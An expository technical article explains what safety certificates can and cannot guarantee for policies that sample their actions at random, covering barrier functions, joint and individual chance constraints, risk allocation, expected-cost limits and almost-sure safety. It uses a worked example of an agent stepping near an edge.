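# What a safety certificate can mean for a policy that samples its actions

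## Policies that draw their actions at random, and what a certificate asserts

A safety certificate is checkable evidence that implies a limit on a system's behaviour, for example that a delivery robot stays off the stairs or that a chatbot does not output a recipe for nerve gas. Control engineers have worked with certificates for more than half a century, mostly for controllers that always respond to the same situation in the same way. Many newer controllers, and nearly all language models in use, instead compute a probability for each possible next action and then draw one at random, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Whoever writes a certificate for such a system therefore has to specify which draws the safety claim covers, over what period, and with what probability.

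### States, actions and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard picture, in which an agent acts on an environment in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, such as the position and speed of a drone or all the text of a conversation so far. The policy is the rule that turns the current state into an action, such as a motor command or the next token (a word or part of a word). The environment responds, and the agent is in a new state. Murphy distinguishes the agent's internal state from the true state of the world, since an agent often sees only part of what matters. Most certificates use a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the whole state and the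 chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A sampled policy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. The probability of action a in state s is written π(a|s). *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) treats a deterministic policy as a sampled one that puts all its probability on a single action, so its definitions cover both. The support of a policy in a state is the set of actions it can draw there, however rarely. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, where each exact value has probability zero, the support is the smallest closed set with probability one.

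A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. An episode is one run from a start state to an end. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. Where an episode ends is partly a matter of choice. They describe balancing a pole on a cart both as an episode that ends when the pole falls and as a task that never ends, and a risk "per episode" means something different in each case. A deployment is all the episodes that run under one certificate, across every copy of the system and every user.

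The unsafe set contains the states or outputs that must never occur. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) lets this set move or grow over time, which is necessary when the policy must avoid another vehicle. Text has no coordinates to check, so a program or a person has to label each output as harmful or harmless.

### Why the policy draws at all

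The oldest reason for choosing actions at random is to help a program learn. A program that always takes the action it currently rates highest never finds out whether another would have been better, so developers make it explore. Under the ε-greedy method, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-rated one otherwise. This randomness can end when training does. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) explains that some algorithms can train a deterministic policy on data gathered by a random one. The certificate has to apply to whichever of the two policies is put into use.

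There are reasons to deploy a random policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions that random policies may cope better with a sudden change in the environment, and that an agent that sees only part of the state may have no good deterministic policy. For example, suppose a robot without memory has to leave one of two identical-looking rooms, one with its door on the left and the other on the right. Any fixed rule would leave it stuck forever in one of the rooms, but choosing a side by coin toss at each attempt would eventually get it out of either.

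Where the actions form a finite list, the network usually outputs a score z(a) for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(z(b)/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. Lowering it towards zero concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring action, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. At any temperature above zero, every action has some probability, so the support is the whole list.

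Language models draw each token this way, usually from a restricted support. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, give the default settings of four open models: temperature 0.6 for two sizes of Llama-3.1 and 0.7 for two sizes of Qwen2.5. By default, Llama-3.1 also draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, a method called top-p sampling. Qwen2.5 uses a similar rule at 0.8 and also draws only from its 20 highest-ranked tokens.

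For continuous actions such as the torque on a joint, the network commonly outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the agent adds noise with standard deviation σ. Implementations often use the same σ in every state to encourage exploration, according to *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A robot arm's commands then vary as much next to a person as in an empty room. A Gaussian also has no outer limit, so unless the software clips the commands, every possible torque is in the support.

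Some robots choose their actions with diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. The model starts from random noise and removes it over several passes until a short sequence of arm positions remains. If half of the human demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, each sample tends to follow one side or the other, while the average of the two paths runs straight into the obstacle. Removing the randomness from a policy therefore does not always make it safer.

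### An agent near an edge

Suppose an agent stands x steps from an edge. At each time step, it moves one step away from the edge with probability 3/4 and one step towards it with probability 1/4. Episodes start at x = 10, and x = 0 is unsafe. A softmax policy with a score of 1.1 for "away" and 0 for "towards" has almost exactly these probabilities at temperature 1. They would be 0.90 and 0.10 at temperature 0.5, and 0.63 and 0.37 at temperature 2.

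The most probable action in every state is to move away from the edge. If an inspector ran the policy with that action at every step, x would go 10, 11, 12 and so on, and the inspector could prove that the agent never reaches the edge. With the same network and weights, an agent that draws its actions at random can fall. The probability that its first ten steps all go towards the edge is (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Longer routes raise the total probability of falling to about one in 59,000 if the episode has no time limit.

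*RL q learning* presents a well-known gridworld with the same feature. An agent walks from a start to a goal beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for a fall, and it takes a random action a tenth of the time. The algorithm Q-learning finds the best route, which runs right along the edge, so the random actions occasionally send the agent over. Another algorithm, Sarsa, takes the random actions into account as it learns and finds a longer path away from the cliff, and Q-learning's route is better than this one only if the agent stops choosing actions at random.

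### Object, theorem and assumptions

A certificate has three parts, and it can fail in any of them: an object that somebody can inspect, a theorem that turns the object into a safety claim, and a set of assumptions under which the theorem holds. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the stochastic barrier function, a type of certificate in which these parts are easy to tell apart.

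The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. Suppose the designer wants the system to stay safe with probability at least 0.99. Then V must never be negative, and it must be at most 1 at every start state and at least 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at every unsafe state. Wherever V is at most 100, its expected value one step later must not exceed its present value. By the theorem, a system with such a function has a probability of at least 0.99 of never entering an unsafe state, whichever start state it begins from. The theorem requires the next state to be a known function of the present state, the action and a random disturbance with a known distribution. The function that gives the next state must also be smooth enough that small changes in its inputs have limited effects.

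These certificates are attractive because their claims cover infinitely long trajectories, but checking a certificate requires looking only one step ahead. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, call certificates of this family "locally checkable proof rules".

An error in the object is the easiest to deal with, since a verifier can search for a state where V breaks one of its conditions. A theorem that does not fit the policy is easier to miss. Chatterjee and colleagues assume a deterministic policy, and so do Mallik and Žikelić, who exclude policies that randomize between actions. Applying either theorem to the most probable action of the agent near the edge would give a correct proof about a different agent, one that always takes that action. Abate and colleagues avoid this by also averaging over the policy's random choice of action when they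 compute the expected next value of V. For a Gaussian policy, one can also treat the mean as the action and count the noise as part of the disturbance. A softmax policy does not fit the smoothness assumption as readily, because it jumps between separate actions.

False assumptions are worse, because rereading the proof does not reveal them. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) stress in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that the guarantee holds for a model fixed at design time. The world in which the controller runs may differ from that model.

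Certificates can also be based on data instead of a model. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) use observed trajectories to train a neural network that serves as V. A theorem from statistics bounds the probability that the certificate's conditions fail on a new trajectory. The central assumption is that the observed trajectories are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the new one.

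Lin and colleagues list what a measured safety score refers to when a language model acts through software tools: the model, the decoding strategy (temperature, top-p and so on), the prompt, the environment, the judge, and a cutoff below which the search ignores improbable trajectories. If any of these changes, the score is for a different system. They assume the judge and the environment are accurate, so the score includes any errors the judge makes.

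### Four places where chance enters

In the notation of Abate and colleagues, with a finite number of states and actions, a trajectory has the probability

μ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here μ is the distribution of start states, π is the policy, and P gives the environment's response to each action. All three are sources of chance. A fourth source, which does not appear in the product, is the random sampling of the data used to estimate the certificate.

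Developers control the policy's own draw more directly than any other source of randomness, because they can lower the temperature, cut the support or shrink σ. It is the only source of randomness in the edge example. Lin and colleagues also count only this source once the prompt is given, because they treat the environment's response to each tool call as fixed.

Giacobbe and colleagues give an example with nearly the same numbers in which the randomness comes from the environment. A robot climbs towards a target at distance 10. Each step moves it forward by 0.01 with probability 3/4 and back by the same amount with probability 1/4. The conditions on a function V of the state do not distinguish this case from a random policy, because they depend only on the combined probability of each next state, Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a). In practice, a developer can read the 3/4 of a softmax policy off the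 network, whereas someone has to measure a slip probability, and it can change. In the same example, a sloping section of the hill makes slips more likely than the certificate assumed. Mallik and Žikelić point out that such quantities, including failure rates and packet losses, are rarely known precisely, and build certificates that hold over a range of values.

Different sources of chance can combine, and making a policy deterministic removes only one of them. If the agent near the edge is on a slippery floor, so that one action in ten has the opposite effect, the sampled policy, which chooses "away" with probability 0.75, moves away with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The policy that always chooses "away" moves away with probability 0.90, so it can still fall.

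A bound can hold for every start state or only on average over start states. Chatterjee and colleagues require the bound to hold for every start. Rickard and colleagues work mainly with deterministic systems whose start is random, so the start is the only source of randomness in a new trajectory, and their bound can hold even if some starts lead to failure. The difference is large near the edge. An agent that starts at x = 1 falls on its first step with probability 1/4, but averaging it with many starts at x = 10 would make this risk look small.

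For a language model the start state is the prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's test score A, over questions x and random draws ε, into two parts:

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x[Var_ε(A)]

The first term is the variance from the choice of questions, and the second is the variance from drawing different answers to the same question. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time. One always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, while the other fails on every prompt with probability 0.01. Both have a total variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, but it comes entirely from the choice of prompt for the first chatbot and entirely from the draws for the second. An evaluator can tell them apart only by drawing repeated answers to the same prompts. The difference matters to a user whose work keeps producing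 a prompt on which the first chatbot always fails. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the draws typically contributed more noise than the choice of questions did.

Building a certificate from data introduces another kind of probability. Rickard and colleagues guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − β, that a new trajectory violates the property with probability at most ε (here a risk level, unrelated to the ε of exploration). The risk ε concerns the next trajectory, while the confidence 1 − β concerns the sample used to build the certificate. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) explains that such a confidence means that repeating the whole procedure many times with fresh data would give a wrong bound in at most a fraction β of the runs. More data can lower ε or β, but it does not change how often the system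 fails.

In the edge example the 3/4 is given, so this source is absent. If somebody had to estimate the 3/4 from 1,000 observed steps, the standard error would be about 0.014. An error of that size would change the calculated chance of a fall from one in 59,000 to roughly one in 29,000 or one in 124,000, depending on its direction.

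## Stating the claim: certain, almost sure, probable, or safe on average

The agent near the edge falls in about one episode in 59,000. Whether that counts as safe depends on what its developer wants to claim. Researchers use at least six kinds of claim. In the formulas below, sₜ is the state after t steps, U is the set of unsafe states, T is the horizon (the number of steps the claim covers) and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

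| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sure safety | sₜ ∉ U for every t, on every trajectory that the policy's support and the environment allow |
| Almost-sure safety | P(sₜ ∈ U for some t ≥ 0) = 0 |
| Probabilistic safety, infinite horizon | P(sₜ ∈ U for some t ≥ 0) ≤ δ |
| Probabilistic safety, finite horizon (joint chance constraint) | P(sₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ |
| Individual chance constraints | P(sₜ ∈ U) ≤ δₜ for each t ≤ T |
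| Expected-cost constraint | E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d |

Each claim implies the one below it, down to the individual chance constraints, if δ stays the same. None of the reverse implications holds in general. Expected cost does not fit into this order because its strength depends on the cost c, the discount γ and the limit d.

The word "constraint" comes from the design of controllers, where a planner looks for the best-performing policy among those that meet a safety condition. Operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity used a condition on the whole outcome when deciding on course corrections before landing. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) reports that the probability of a successful landing had to be at least 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity.

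### Certain, almost certain and probable

Sure safety is the usual standard for deterministic controllers. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, define it as forward invariance, which means that every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there for all time. For a sampled policy, this must hold for every action in the support, however rarely the policy draws it. The agent near the edge starts ten steps away, so it is surely safe for only nine steps.

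Almost-sure safety is weaker than certain safety only when the actions or the environment's responses vary continuously. If a car draws its steering angle uniformly from an interval and exactly one angle leads to a crash, the probability of a crash is zero, but that angle is still in the support. When the actions and responses come from finite lists, any route from a given start to the unsafe set is a finite series of events that each have a positive probability, so the whole route has a positive probability too. An almost-surely safe language model therefore cannot produce a harmful text at all, which in practice means removing tokens from its support.

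A limit that holds for all time also holds for any finite horizon, but a limit for a finite horizon may not hold for all time. Cosner and colleagues point out that a system with unbounded disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, will leave any bounded safe set with probability 1, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs. If gusts push a drone out of its permitted area with probability one in a million at each step, the risk over 1,000 steps is about one in a thousand, but a drone that never lands will eventually leave with probability 1. The agent near the edge avoids this because its safe region is unbounded and the agent tends to move deeper inside, so the danger shrinks quickly.

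### Risk per step and risk per episode

An individual chance constraint limits the probability of being in the unsafe set at one step, while a joint constraint limits the probability of being there at least once during the episode. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that joint constraints are generally the more meaningful definition of safety when the horizon is finite. Individual constraints are popular for systems that run indefinitely, where the probability of staying safe forever is often zero.

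Over a long episode, the probability of failure can be much higher than it is at any single step. If each of 1,000 steps fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the episode stays safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and fails with probability about 0.63.

Without independence, the same risk per step can produce almost any risk per episode. If one episode in 1,000 is unsafe at every step and the others are safe throughout, the risk is 0.001 per step and 0.001 per episode. If every episode has 1,000 steps and exactly one unsafe step, equally likely to be any of them, the risk per step is still 0.001, but every episode fails. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) warn in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that controllers with only short-term limits can become unsafe over longer periods because these small risks accumulate.

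A developer doesn't have to assume that the risks at different steps are independent if the risk of the next step is at most r from every safe state, whatever happened before. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition of this kind. Under this condition, H steps all stay safe with probability at least (1 − r)ᴴ. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step episode to no more than 1 per cent, r can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.00001.

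This bound assumes the worst safe state at every step, which makes it useless for the agent near the edge. At x = 1 the agent falls on the next step with probability 1/4, so the guaranteed probability of surviving 1,000 steps is (3/4)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. In fact the agent rarely falls, because it hardly ever reaches x = 1.

### Dividing an episode's risk among its steps

Boole's inequality connects individual and joint constraints without any assumption about independence. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

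P(s₁ ∈ U or s₂ ∈ U or … or s_T ∈ U) ≤ P(s₁ ∈ U) + P(s₂ ∈ U) + … + P(s_T ∈ U)

If the limits δₜ of the individual constraints add up to no more than δ, satisfying every individual constraint guarantees the joint one. Planners use this substitution because the joint probability is an integral over all the steps at once, whereas each individual probability follows from a simple formula when the noise is Gaussian and the boundaries are straight.

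The planner must still choose the size of each δₜ. This choice is called risk allocation, a name that *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces to work by Ono and Williams in 2008. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same method, replacing a joint constraint with individual ones.

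The simplest allocation gives each step an equal share, δ/T. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes equal shares as generally conservative. For example, a robot might spend 90 steps crossing an empty hall and 10 steps going through a narrow doorway, with a total risk limit of 1 per cent. Equal shares allow a risk of 0.0001 at each step. The robot doesn't need its shares in the hall, where there is nothing to hit, but in the doorway such a small limit may force it to slow down or take another route. Giving the whole 1 per cent to the doorway steps allows each of them a risk of 0.001, ten times as much, for the same total.

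Some algorithms find such allocations by alternating between planning a path with fixed shares and improving the shares for that path. Others move risk from steps where the limit makes no difference to steps where it does. The path and the shares can also be optimized together, but the resulting problem is harder to solve. In a numerical example with a joint limit of 0.03, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with an iterative allocation. With equal shares, the true probability of failure was far below 0.03, so the controller was more cautious than it had to be. The iterative allocation brought that probability very close to 0.03.

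Even the best allocation cannot remove the slack in Boole's inequality. As *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) explains, the inequality ignores correlations. A robot that is inside a forbidden area at one step is likely to be there at the next, and the sum counts both steps. Schmid and colleagues give an example in which this overcounting leads a planner to the wrong policy. One policy becomes unsafe at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, so its sum is 0.3. Another is unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. A planner that minimizes the sum chooses the second policy, which is twice as likely to become unsafe.

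How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. A sum of 0.01 cannot overstate the true risk by more than 0.01, and Ono and colleagues consider the loss trivial in most practical problems with limits that low. The loss can be large when the limit is loose. Schmid and colleagues planned the movements of a simulated vehicle moving at constant speed under random disturbances. The cost of each step was the squared distance from a target, and the lowest-cost positions were in the unsafe area. For a required safety probability of 0.6, their method, which handles the joint constraint directly, found a policy with an expected cost of 4,122, while a method based on Boole's inequality found one with an expected cost of 5,822. For a required probability of 0.1, the expected costs were 1,522 and 4,113.

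In a different layout, the researchers tuned both methods until each policy's true probability of staying safe was 0.9. The direct method still scored slightly better, at 7,260 against 7,580 (lower is better). The difference came from episodes that had already failed. The policy based on Boole's inequality left the unsafe area as fast as it could, since every further step there added to the penalty. The direct method's policy carried on through the area, because an episode that has failed once cannot violate the joint constraint again.

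### Safe on average

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits an expected cost instead of a probability. The designer chooses a cost c for each state and action, and the policy must keep the expected total below a limit d, with later costs given less weight by a discount γ between 0 and 1. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list 22 representative works that limit expected cumulative cost and only four that use joint chance constraints. They say expected cost is popular because it has the same form as the reward, so much of the same theory applies to both.

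If the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, with no discount, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. This is also the sum on the right-hand side of Boole's inequality. Wachi and colleagues use this fact to prove that a policy with an expected cost of at most δ meets the joint chance constraint with the same δ. The converse is false. If one episode in 100 has 500 unsafe steps and the rest have none, the risk per episode is 0.01 but the expected cost is 5.

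The choice of d and γ can also make the constraint ineffective. A limit of d = 1 permits one unsafe step in every episode. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at t = 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 to the discounted sum, so a policy that is certain to fail at that step satisfies a limit of 0.01.

When a constraint limits accumulated damage only on average, the damage can still differ greatly between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that can repeatedly go left, each time earning one unit of reward and suffering one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the expected damage must not exceed 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step is also optimal, with the same average reward. This policy leads to no damage in one episode out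 of six, but more than 5 units in about one out of three.

An expected cost can express a joint chance constraint exactly if each trajectory as a whole is given a cost of 1 if it is ever unsafe and 0 if it never is. The expected cost is then the probability of failure. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend a training algorithm to such costs. They used it to train movement skills for a humanoid robot and collision-free navigation for a small drone, though some assumptions of their theorems did not hold in these experiments.

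### A coin toss at the start

A joint chance constraint is also an average, because its probability is taken over the policy's own random draws. Suppose a policy tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode, then acts safely throughout in 99 per cent of episodes and heads straight for the edge in the other 1 per cent. This policy satisfies a 99 per cent joint constraint, but given the result of the toss, the risk in that episode is either zero or close to 100 per cent.

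Planners have a reason to choose such policies, which can lower the average cost while keeping the average risk within a limit. In an example by Ono and colleagues, one path has a cost of 20 and fails with probability 0.5 per cent, while another has a cost of 10 and fails with probability 1.5 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, a deterministic planner must take the first path. A planner that tosses a fair coin between the two has an average risk of 1 per cent and an average cost of 15.

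The same thing happened in a larger path-planning problem with a risk limit of 2 per cent. The best single policy had an expected path length of 130.8 and a risk of 0.64 per cent. The best mixture used that policy 17 per cent of the time, and otherwise a policy with an expected length of 98.7 and a risk of 2.28 per cent. This reduced the expected length to 104.2 and brought the overall risk to exactly 2 per cent, but the robot ran a risk above the limit in 83 per cent of episodes. Across 200 problems with randomly placed obstacles, mixing improved on the best single policy in only 37, often only marginally, and made no difference in the rest.

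Schmid and colleagues prove that, under a joint chance constraint, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies, choosing one at random at the start. These policies must also track whether the episode has already failed. The researchers call the result potentially "controversial", because the optimal policy may deliberately break the safety constraint to reduce cost. In a fishery model, they maximised the catch over 100 steps while requiring a probability of at least 75 per cent that the fish stock stayed above a critical level throughout. When a collapse was likely, the optimal policy was to try to catch the remaining fish. In their view, this kind of constraint suits tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state and in which a second violation does no further harm.

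A policy can act on an earlier coin toss only if the result is stored somewhere. A language model's state is the text so far, so the text can store it. If the model opens with a particular sentence 1 per cent of the time, and harmful text nearly always follows that sentence, then sampling the opening serves as the coin toss.

A stricter kind of guarantee holds from every safe state that the policy can reach:

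P(s_k ∈ U for some k from t to t + H, given sₜ = s) ≤ δ for every t and every reachable safe state s

This excludes the reckless coin toss, as long as the state includes the result. The 2025 paper by Mestres and colleagues gives a guarantee of this form. The guarantee holds from every starting state in the safe set, so it applies again from each safe state the system reaches.

Few sampled policies can satisfy this condition with a small δ. The agent near the edge is very unlikely to fall from x = 10, but it can reach x = 1, and from there it falls with probability 1/3. Any system that can fail only by drifting gradually into danger must pass through states like this before it fails.

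Wang, Jing and colleagues require something in between, namely that at every moment the probability of staying safe for the coming period, averaged over the states the system may have reached by then, is at least 1 − δ. The reckless coin toss still passes with δ = 0.01, because the average after the toss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. An average may be enough for a company that counts accidents across a large fleet, but a passenger in a car that has just drawn the reckless policy needs the guarantee that holds from every state.

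### Every start, the average start, and confidence

The start state raises the same issue as the coin. Wisniewski and Bujorianu, in *Safety of Stochastic Systems*, call a bound p on the risk from every start state strong p-safety, and a bound on the average over a start distribution μ weak p-safety:

strong: P(reach U from s) ≤ p for every start s
weak: Σ_s μ(s) · P(reach U from s) ≤ p

Strong safety implies weak safety for any distribution, but weak safety guarantees only that the risk from a particular start s is at most p/μ(s). If a chatbot has an average risk of 0.001, its risk can be as high as 0.1 on a prompt that makes up 1 per cent of its traffic, and it can fail every time on a prompt that makes up 0.1 per cent. A weak guarantee can also stop holding when users begin to send different prompts, even if the policy stays the same.

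A claim that rests on data has a second probability, the confidence 1 − β, outside the first:

P_data( P(failure) ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − β

Quoting only the smaller of β and δ can understate the risk. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the procedure may produce a false bound for one data set in 20, and the true risk could then be anything up to 1. Before anyone collects the data, we can conclude only that a future episode fails with probability at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5 per cent.

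The order of "for every start" and "with confidence" also matters. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) aim to guarantee that, for each start state, the bound is true with confidence at least 1 − β. This is weaker than confidence 1 − β that the bounds for all start states are true together. With 100 start states and β = 0.01, every data set could produce one false bound, for a start state that varies between data sets. If the number of start states is finite, Boole's inequality gives a confidence level for all the bounds together. For example, if each of the 100 bounds has confidence 0.9999, all of them hold together with confidence at least 0.99. The 2026 paper by Mestres and colleagues applies the same inequality to successive policy updates during training, so the confidence falls linearly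 with the number of updates.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee also contains an "if": with confidence 1 − β, if the procedure accepts the system, then the system is safe to the stated degree. So β limits the share of all data sets for which the procedure wrongly accepts a system, but the share of acceptances that are wrong can be much higher. If a procedure with β = 0.05 accepts an unsafe design for 5 per cent of data sets, all of those acceptances are wrong. A developer who keeps collecting new data and rerunning the procedure until it accepts will eventually get that design certified.

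### A form for the complete claim

A complete probabilistic claim fills in every bracket of this sentence:

> When [the policy, with its sampling settings] runs in [the environment] from [every start state in a set, or a random start state with a given distribution], it reaches [the unsafe set, as labelled by a given judge] within [the horizon] with probability at most [δ]. The probability is taken over [the sources of chance] and applies [before the first draw, or from every safe state reached]. This whole claim holds with confidence at least [1 − β] over [the data].

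The agent near the edge needs no data and no judge, so its version is shorter:

> The policy starts at x = 10, on ground where nobody slips, and each step takes it away from the edge with probability 3/4 and towards it with probability 1/4. The probability that it ever reaches x = 0 is at most 1/59,049, however many steps it takes. This probability is over the policy's random draws, as assessed before the first one.

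## Ruling out unsafe actions altogether

The agent near the edge can fall only by drawing "towards" at x = 1. If its software forbids that action there, the agent always moves from 1 to 2, and its risk drops from 1/59,049 to zero. The rest of the policy can stay the same. The agent still draws its actions at random elsewhere and can still reach x = 1, but no series of draws can take it over the edge.

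### The support condition

When the actions and the environment's responses come from finite lists, a policy is almost surely safe from a given start exactly when every finite sequence of sampled actions and responses that leads to the unsafe set has probability zero. If one such sequence has positive probability, so does failure. Conversely, every failure happens after a finite number of steps, so it follows one of these sequences. There are only countably many of them, so if each has probability zero, the total probability of failure is also zero.

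The support of a softmax policy includes every available action, so the policy meets the condition only if every action is safe in every state the agent can reach, or if something else restricts which actions can be sampled. The same is true of a policy with unclipped Gaussian noise. More training can make a fatal action rarer but does not remove it from the support.

Top-p sampling does rule out some actions, but which ones it rules out can depend on small differences in the scores. At temperature 0.5, the agent near the edge chooses "away" with probability 0.9002. This exceeds a top-p limit of 0.9, so the software drops "towards" everywhere and the agent cannot fall. If further training lowered the score for "away" from 1.1 to 1.09, its probability would be 0.898, the software would keep "towards", and the risk of a fall would rise from zero to about one in three billion. That risk is negligible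 for most purposes, but it would make a claim of almost-sure safety false.

Failure can become unavoidable before the last fatal action, so forbidding that action is not always enough. A car travelling at 100 km/h on a narrow road, 20 metres from a wall, will hit the wall whatever the driver does next. A developer therefore has to work backwards from the unsafe states. Starting with all the safe states, they delete each state in which every action has some chance of leading out of the states that remain, and repeat this until there are none left to delete. In every remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the system among the remaining states. A sampled policy is almost surely safe if it starts in one of these states and its support contains only such actions in every state it reaches. In the finite case, a policy must meet this condition to be almost surely safe.

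*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) proves a version of this for continuous states and actions. If the system's behaviour varies continuously, a closed and bounded safe region has a largest subset in which a suitable controller can keep the system forever with probability one. This subset may be empty.

The set of safe states is empty for the agent near the edge on the slippery floor, where one action in ten has the opposite effect. Even "away" can take the agent from x = 1 over the edge, so the developer has to delete x = 1. This makes x = 2 unacceptable, then x = 3, and so on without end. Forbidding "towards" at x = 1 still reduces the risk from about one in 4,800 to one in 12,600, but no choice of actions brings it to zero.

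### All or nothing on an infinite horizon

On the slippery floor, the agent will probably never fall, although it could fall from any position. In a bounded space this cannot happen, according to a theorem by Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They consider systems in which the next state is a function f(x, d) of the present state x and a random disturbance d, and they make three assumptions:

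- The safe region is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- The function f is continuous.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, whose support is a known compact set D.

Under these assumptions, either the safe region contains a non-empty set that the system can never leave, whatever disturbances from D occur, or the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state.

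Let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x, and suppose V is positive somewhere. By compactness and continuity, V reaches a maximum m at some state. Its value there is the average of its values at the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. None of these values exceeds m, so they can average m only if V almost surely equals m at the next state. The system therefore almost surely stays among the states where V equals m, and since these are all safe, m must be 1. The assumption about the support also rules out exceptions of probability zero, because if some disturbance in D led out of this set, all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, and together they would have positive probability.

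The probability of long-term safety can still lie between 0 and 1 for a particular start, if the system may or may not reach the set it can never leave. But if there is no such set, that probability is 0 from every start.

A softmax policy with continuous states does not fit this model directly either, because it jumps between actions. Wu and colleagues credit the first half of the result to Ilya Tkachev and Alessandro Abate, who assume only that the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the present state. Their version covers a softmax policy with continuous scores in a continuous environment, but it does not automatically cover top-p sampling, which can abruptly drop an action from the support.

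The theorem does not cover the original agent near the edge because the agent's safe region has no upper end. From position x, the agent stays safe forever with probability 1 − (1/3)ˣ. This probability rises towards 1 as x grows but has no maximum, so the proof fails at its first step.

Now suppose a wall stops the agent from going beyond x = 10, so that it stays there if it draws "away". The ten safe positions form a compact set, any function on a finite set of separate points is continuous, and the disturbance takes only two values, so all three assumptions hold. From any safe position, at most ten steps "towards" in a row take the agent over the edge, so there is no set of safe positions that it can never leave. By the theorem, it eventually falls with probability one.

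To find out how long this takes, let mₓ be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from x to x − 1 for the first time. At the wall, it uses one step and has to try again with probability 3/4:

m₁₀ = 1 + (3/4) · m₁₀, so m₁₀ = 4

Elsewhere, a step in the wrong direction takes it to x + 1, and it first has to come back:

mₓ = 1 + (3/4) · (mₓ₊₁ + mₓ), so mₓ = 4 + 3 · mₓ₊₁

This gives 4, 16, 52, 160, 484, 1,456, 4,372, 13,120, 39,364 and 118,096 steps for the ten stages from x = 10 to the edge. The total is 177,124, or 3¹¹ − 23. Two thirds of that time passes after the agent first reaches x = 1.

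At one step per second, the agent lasts about two days on average. With the wall at x = 20, it would last about 10.5 billion steps, or more than 330 years. The probability of staying safe forever is zero in both cases, so it does little to help someone decide whether to run the agent for an afternoon. A bound over a finite horizon is more informative, and martingale certificates can provide one.

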